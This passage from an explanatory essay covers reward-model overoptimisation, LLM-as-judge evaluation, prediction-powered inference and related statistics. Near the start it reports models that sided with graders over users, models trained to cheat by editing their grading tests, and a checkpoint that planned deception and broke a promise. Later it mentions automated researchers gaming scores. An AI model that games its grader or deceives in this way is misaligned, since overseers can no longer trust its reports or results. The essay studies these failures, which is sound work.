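The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar pattern.

To check whether the later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better, the researchers also used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. The documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Averaged over 14 tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the others. The results changed much less when the documents set two of the others against each other, although better absorption should have affected every pair. Of the four main programming tests, two clearly showed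 the increase in siding with the grader and two gave mixed results.

The method also picked out models that other researchers had trained to cheat by editing the tests that graded them. In one test of programming style, the ordinary gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 points, and the version that cheated shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shifts were only 2 points for the ordinary version and 15 for the one that cheated.

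This is good evidence that beliefs about the grader influenced the model's behaviour more late in this training run than early on. This affects whether a student can become more accurate than its teacher, because a student that follows the grader will repeat any of the grader's errors it can predict, even those it can recognise as errors. In one example, the late checkpoint described its plan as deception in its written reasoning, then broke the promise.

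The experiment does not establish that the grader's approval had replaced the task as the model's goal. The model might have sought approval as a means to some other goal, and this method cannot be used to distinguish the two. The evidence for an increase comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and fine-tuning on the documents may have changed the models in other ways. These checkpoints also had no safety training, unlike the o3 that OpenAI released.

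### Searching for stable crystals

Materials scientists face the same problem when they minimise a learned estimate instead of maximising it. To predict a compound's crystal structure, they search for the arrangement of atoms with the lowest energy. A learned potential makes the search much faster, but the search then favours arrangements whose energy the potential underestimates. *Shotgun crystal structure prediction using machine-learned formation energies* (2023) adds that models trained on ordinary data, which contains mostly high-energy arrangements, generally do not work for the low-energy ones the search is meant to find.

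In *Accelerating crystal structure prediction by machine-learning interatomic potentials with active learning* (2018), Podryabinkin, Tikhonov and colleagues retrained their potential during the search and recalculated the best candidates with DFT. They found the main known forms of carbon and boron, as well as a new 54-atom boron structure. *De novo exploration and self-guided learning of potential-energy surfaces* (2019) similarly describes a repeated search that adds DFT calculations for selected structures to the training data. In *Accelerating high-throughput searches for new alloys with active learning of interatomic potentials* (2018), Gubaev, Podryabinkin and colleagues let the algorithm choose which structures needed a DFT calculation. In all three alloy systems they searched, they found stable structures that were missing from a large database.

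DFT corresponds to the large reward model in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Recalculating the top-ranked structures with DFT can reveal the potential's departures from DFT, but not cases where DFT itself ranks a structure too highly. Detecting that error would require making the material and measuring it.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to optimise less, by considering fewer candidates, stopping training early or penalising KL divergence. This gives up some of the improvement a better grader would have allowed. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the true score reached at a given KL divergence, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Finding the best stopping point also requires some true scores, because the grader's score keeps rising after the true score peaks.

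Developers can also collect new ratings of the student's latest answers and retrain the reward model. If they split the same amount of optimisation into k rounds, the reinforcement-learning formula predicts an extra gain in true score of

β × d × log k

Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from eight to 16, although the first takes one extra round of labelling and the second takes eight. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also notes that each round helps less than the one before. The prediction assumes α and β stay the same across rounds, which Gao and colleagues did not test. New ratings from the same judges also repeat any systematic errors in their earlier ones.

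*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) recommends another remedy: using several reward models and distrusting answers on which they disagree. If one grader wrongly gives an answer 30 and two others give it 4 and 5, taking the lowest score removes the answer's advantage. But this requires several evaluations per answer and may also penalise good but unusual answers. The method fails when the graders share an error, as language models often do.

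The remaining option is to obtain true scores for a sample of the student's answers throughout training. Checking the verifier only before training is not enough, because its error rate changes as the student changes. *Checking the Checkers* finds that models trained on rewards they generate themselves can collapse without an outside check, and that even occasional verification can prevent this. Each true score may require an expert's time, a laboratory measurement or a wait for the outcome. Developers who also train on these scores need separate ones to judge the result.

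## Testing whether the student has passed its teacher

A developer with no separate true scores might test the student on labels from its teacher. That test measures fidelity to the teacher, so no student can score higher than a perfect copy of the teacher.

### Test labels made by the teacher

Suppose a teacher is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, while its student is right on 95% and errs independently of the teacher. The student matches the teacher's label when both are right (0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of questions) or both are wrong (0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%), so it scores 86% against the teacher's labels. The table compares this student with other models on the same test.

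| Model | True accuracy | Score on the teacher's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the teacher | 90% | 100% |
| Student that corrects a fifth of the teacher's mistakes and adds none | 92% | 98% |
| Student that corrects four fifths of them and adds none | 98% | 92% |
| Student with independent errors | 95% | 86% |
| Model that is always right | 100% | 90% |

When the teacher's answers are used to grade two students that differ from it only by correcting its mistakes, the more accurate student scores lower, because it loses a point for every correction. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that grading this way always reverses the ranking of models that are right wherever the teacher is right. They also used answers from Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on the multiple-choice test MMLU, to grade the ten models that led that test. The ranking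 changed a great deal but did not fully reverse.

A judge that is usually right can still rank models in the wrong order. If it grades 85% of each model's answers correctly, its score for a model can be up to 15 points too high or too low. The order is therefore guaranteed to be right only when two models' true scores differ by more than 30 points, and leading models often differ by two or three.

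Tests of the judges can also contain model-made labels. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), experts scored 15 of the 54 items in a test of code quality, and a model calibrated on expert scores labelled the other 39. A judge's agreement with the test's labels therefore mostly measures how closely it matches that model.

A developer who knows a judge's error rates can correct its scores. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. For a model with true accuracy a, the expected score is

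score = 0.9a + 0.3(1 − a) = 0.3 + 0.6a

A model that is right half the time scores 60%, and one that is right 95% of the time scores 87%. The score matches the true accuracy only at 75%. The true accuracy can be recovered as (score − 0.3)/0.6, but only if the judge's error rates are the same for every model.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested that assumption on 35 coding agents and 250 programming problems, using software tests to check which solutions worked. The error rates of all three judges depended on which agent wrote the solution. In eight of 60 comparisons between two versions of an agent, the judge's scores indicated a clear improvement that the software tests did not confirm.

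Correcting the scores with the judge's error rates on the older version made the comparisons less accurate. For example, suppose both versions are right half the time and the judge accepts 90% of right answers from each, but it accepts 30% of the old version's wrong answers and 36% of the new one's. The scores are 60% and 63%. The correction changes these to 50% and 55%, which increases the false gain from 3 points to 5. In Li's data, the correction raised the typical error of a comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Some of that increase may be noise, because the correction also magnifies uncertainty in the estimated error rates.

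### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the question

Li and Cai show that without true labels, a developer may be unable to tell whether the student has passed its teacher, even after observing both on unlimited data. In their example, each case has three properties, u, z and v, each independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. The teacher answers 2u + z + v. The student cannot use v, so it learns 2u + z. The truth is u/2 + v in world A and −u/2 − v in world B.

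| | Teacher's mean squared error | Student's mean squared error | Student's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 3.25 | 4.25 | −1 |
| World B | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3 |

The cases, the teacher's answers and the student's answers are the same in both worlds, so no calculation from them can show whether the student is more accurate than the teacher. The best training labels also differ between the worlds. With a second teacher that answers −2u + z − v, the best mixture of the two teachers' answers gives the first teacher a weight of 5/8 in world A and 3/8 in world B.

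True labels supply the missing information. With t for the teacher's answer, s for the student's and y for the truth, as before, the student's gain is

gain = average of (t² − s²) − 2 × average of y(t − s)

The first average can be computed without true labels and equals 1 in both worlds. The second is 1 in world A and −1 in world B, which gives the gains of −1 and 3. In this example, one accurate label is enough to tell the two worlds apart, because y(t − s) is positive for every case in world A and negative for every case in world B.

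Real problems have more than two possible truths, and their labels contain noise. The number of labels needed then grows with the inverse square of the gain, so detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many. Checking many candidates at once can also take more labels. In Li and Cai's simulations, 175 true labels were enough to find the direction of two unrelated gains with 90% reliability, and 749 were enough for 256 unrelated gains. Their theory covers squared error and linear students, and they tested it only on synthetic data.

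The formula also shows that only disagreements need labelling to estimate the gain, because t − s is 0 where the student and teacher agree. Suppose they disagree on 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. An expert labels 50 of these disagreements, chosen at random, and finds the student right on 35. That suggests the student corrects the teacher on about 70 of the 100 and introduces errors on about 30, a gain of 4 percentage points, give or take about 2. Fifty questions chosen at random from the whole set would have included only about five disagreements. But labelling only disagreements leaves the accuracy of both models unknown, because it misses the errors they share.

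The same ambiguity affects attempts to remove a judge's biases without true labels. Language-model judges often prefer longer answers, and a developer can adjust for length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that this helped on a test where length was unrelated to quality. But on a set of summaries with human ratings, longer summaries tended to be better (correlation 0.79), and the adjustment made it harder to find the best ones. A developer needs human ratings to know whether length is related to quality.

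### Prediction-powered inference

True labels are expensive, so it helps to combine a few of them with many approximate ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for this. To estimate an average, such as a student's accuracy, it uses approximate labels for N cases and both kinds of label for n others:

estimate = average approximate label over the N cases − average of (approximate − true) over the n cases

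The second term measures the approximate labels' bias and removes it. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of (approximate − true)/n + variance of approximate/N)

Suppose a judge accepts 78% of a student's answers to 10,000 questions. Experts and the judge both check 200 more answers, chosen at random. The judge accepts 160, but the experts reject 20 of those and accept 6 of the 40 that the judge rejected. The judge therefore accepted 14 more answers than the experts did, or 7% of the 200, so the corrected estimate is 78 − 7 = 71%.

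| Method | Estimated accuracy | 95% margin of error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 78% | 0.8 |
| Experts alone | 73% | 6.2 |
| Judge corrected by experts | 71% | 5.0 |

The judge's margin of error is the smallest, but it covers only chance variation, not the bias. The corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 307 expert labels. The corrected estimate is lower than the experts' own figure because the judge accepted 80% of answers in the small sample and 78% in the large one, which suggests that the small sample was slightly easier.

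The sample that the experts label must be random, and *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the approximate labels must not depend on the test data. A judge trained on the same 200 expert labels would look more accurate than it is. An independent but poor judge does not bias the estimate, but it can widen the margin of error. *PPI++* (2023) limits this widening by adjusting the judge's weight, from none to full. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that the share of true labels saved is about the square of the correlation between approximate and true labels, so a correlation of 0.6 saves about 36%.

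To compare a student with its teacher, a developer can apply the formula to the difference between their scores on each question. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) did this for machine-translation systems in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*. When they used only scores from one language-model judge, their 95% intervals contained the true difference about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time. They also found that it helps to give both systems the same sentences. With human ratings alone, using different sentences increased the variance of the comparison by an average of 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset.

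A judge may only slightly reduce the need for true labels in such a comparison. With 80 labelled problems, Li's corrected intervals for the difference between two coding agents were only 5% narrower than intervals from the true labels alone. Two versions of an agent mostly succeed on the same problems, so there are few differences for the judge to detect.

### The factor-of-two limit

Judges are least useful for evaluating the strongest models. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, the squared correlation between its scores and the true scores is at most one half. In that case, even with unlimited judge scores, no correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

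For example, if a student gets 5 of 100 answers wrong and a judge misjudges 5 of the 100, the judge at best rejects all 5 wrong answers and 5 right ones. Half of its rejections are false alarms, and the squared correlation is about 0.47. In the earlier example, where the teacher is 90% accurate and the student is 95% accurate with independent errors, the squared correlation is only 0.25, so using the teacher as the judge would reduce the number of true labels needed by about a quarter.

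The proof assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, that the developer picks the answers to label at random, and that the estimate is unbiased. It also assumes that the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. Larger savings are therefore possible where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

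In tests on MMLU and a set of chatbot conversations, Dorner and colleagues found savings below a factor of two, often well below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Savings rose somewhat when the judge gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts. The factor then slightly exceeded two for one model that was 5% less accurate than its judge, but stayed below two for the strongest models.

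A developer can avoid assuming random sampling by using the judge's scores to choose which answers to label. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, sorted answers into ten groups by judge score, labelled the same share of each group and averaged the human labels. In their main tests, adding a prediction-powered correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%, because the grouping had already used most of the judge's information. They also found that a more precise score for each system does not always make it easier to pick the best system.

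*Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranks a new model without any human labels for it. The method learns each judge's biases from older models and assumes that they also apply to the new one. On a large set of chatbot comparisons, it estimated human rankings better than the alternatives the paper tested. But Li's coding results give a reason to doubt that a judge's biases stay the same for new models, at least for judges of code. The paper also proves that more judge comparisons cannot remove the uncertainty in the original human ratings.

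### Measurement error and small test sets

True labels in the sciences are measurements, which have their own errors. Reents and colleagues put the experimental uncertainty in formation energies at about 25 meV per atom, and possibly above 70 meV per atom when the values come from different databases. Their corrected predictions differed from experiment by about 50 meV per atom.

If measurement errors are independent of a model's errors, their squares add:

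(apparent error)² = (model's error)² + (measurement error)²

If the test measurements have an error of 25, a perfect model would appear to be off by 25, and a model with an apparent error of 50 would have a true error of about 43 (all figures are root-mean-square errors). If the measurement error were 70, an apparent error of 50 would be impossible unless the model's errors were related to the measurement errors. They can be related if the training and test measurements share a systematic error. For example, if a laboratory's instrument always reads 20 too high, a student trained on its readings will learn to predict values that are 20 too high, and a test on other readings from that instrument will count this as accuracy.

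Independent measurement errors add the same amount, on average, to the squared errors of the student and the teacher, so they do not bias the comparison. They do make a real difference harder to detect.

Small test sets have the same effect. Reents and colleagues note that an earlier correction by Gong and colleagues was tested on only 229 materials, but the test sets Reents and colleagues used had only about 277 compounds each. If the errors of two methods on the same compound typically differ by 40 meV per atom, the average difference over 277 compounds has a margin of error of nearly 5 meV per atom. Detecting the gap of 3 meV per atom between their two corrected methods would then take nearly 700 compounds. Repeating the test with different splits shows how much the choice of training compounds matters, but it doesn't add compounds.

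Yes-or-no tests need a similar number of questions. If a student is 2 percentage points more accurate than its teacher and they disagree on 10% of questions, the test needs nearly 1,000 questions for the gain to exceed the 95% margin of error.

### Fresh tests

A large test set stops being a fair test once developers use it to choose between models. Suppose a developer tries 100 versions of a student on the same 500 questions, and every version is truly 80% accurate. Each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points. If these variations are independent, the highest score will be about 84.5%, but the version that earned it will still have an expected score of 80% on new questions.

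Developers or automated systems can also raise the score in ways unrelated to the intended skill. Wen and colleagues report that their automated researchers found several ways to raise their scores without solving the task. Some of these shortcuts also worked on test questions from a different source, so changing the source is not always enough. Wen and colleagues recommend testing the resulting methods on entirely new datasets. The developer should finalize the model and the method of analysis before using the new data, and should use that data only once.

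### Checks without true labels

When nobody can supply true labels, a developer can look for contradictions. For example, a judge that compares two answers should reach the same verdict when their order is swapped. If its verdicts conflict on 12% of pairs, at least one of the two verdicts on each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 6% of all its verdicts are wrong. The real figure may be much higher, because a judge can be wrong in both orders. A student that copies a consistent teacher exactly will pass this check even though it repeats all the teacher's systematic errors.

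Agreement between models has the same weakness. When all nine judges in Kohli's panel gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

Researchers can also test the student on related problems with known answers. A chemist can run a new method on systems small enough for a near-exact calculation, and a software developer can plant faults in a program and count how many a reviewing model finds. These tests can reveal consistent errors, but only of the kinds they include, so a model that finds most of the planted faults may still miss other kinds.

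Success on easier problems may not carry over to harder ones either. Li tested the coding judges again on eight versions of another agent, OpenHands. The more capable the version, the more of its failed solutions the judges accepted, with a rank correlation of 0.94. A developer who had checked the judges only on solutions from weaker agents would have underestimated how often they accept failed solutions from stronger ones.

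When true labels arrive late, a developer can record the student's and the teacher's predictions now and compare them with the outcomes later. This can reveal errors the two models share, but not in cases whose outcome nobody observes, such as the untested moles in the earlier example. By the time the outcomes arrive, the developer may also have replaced the student with a newer version that makes different mistakes.
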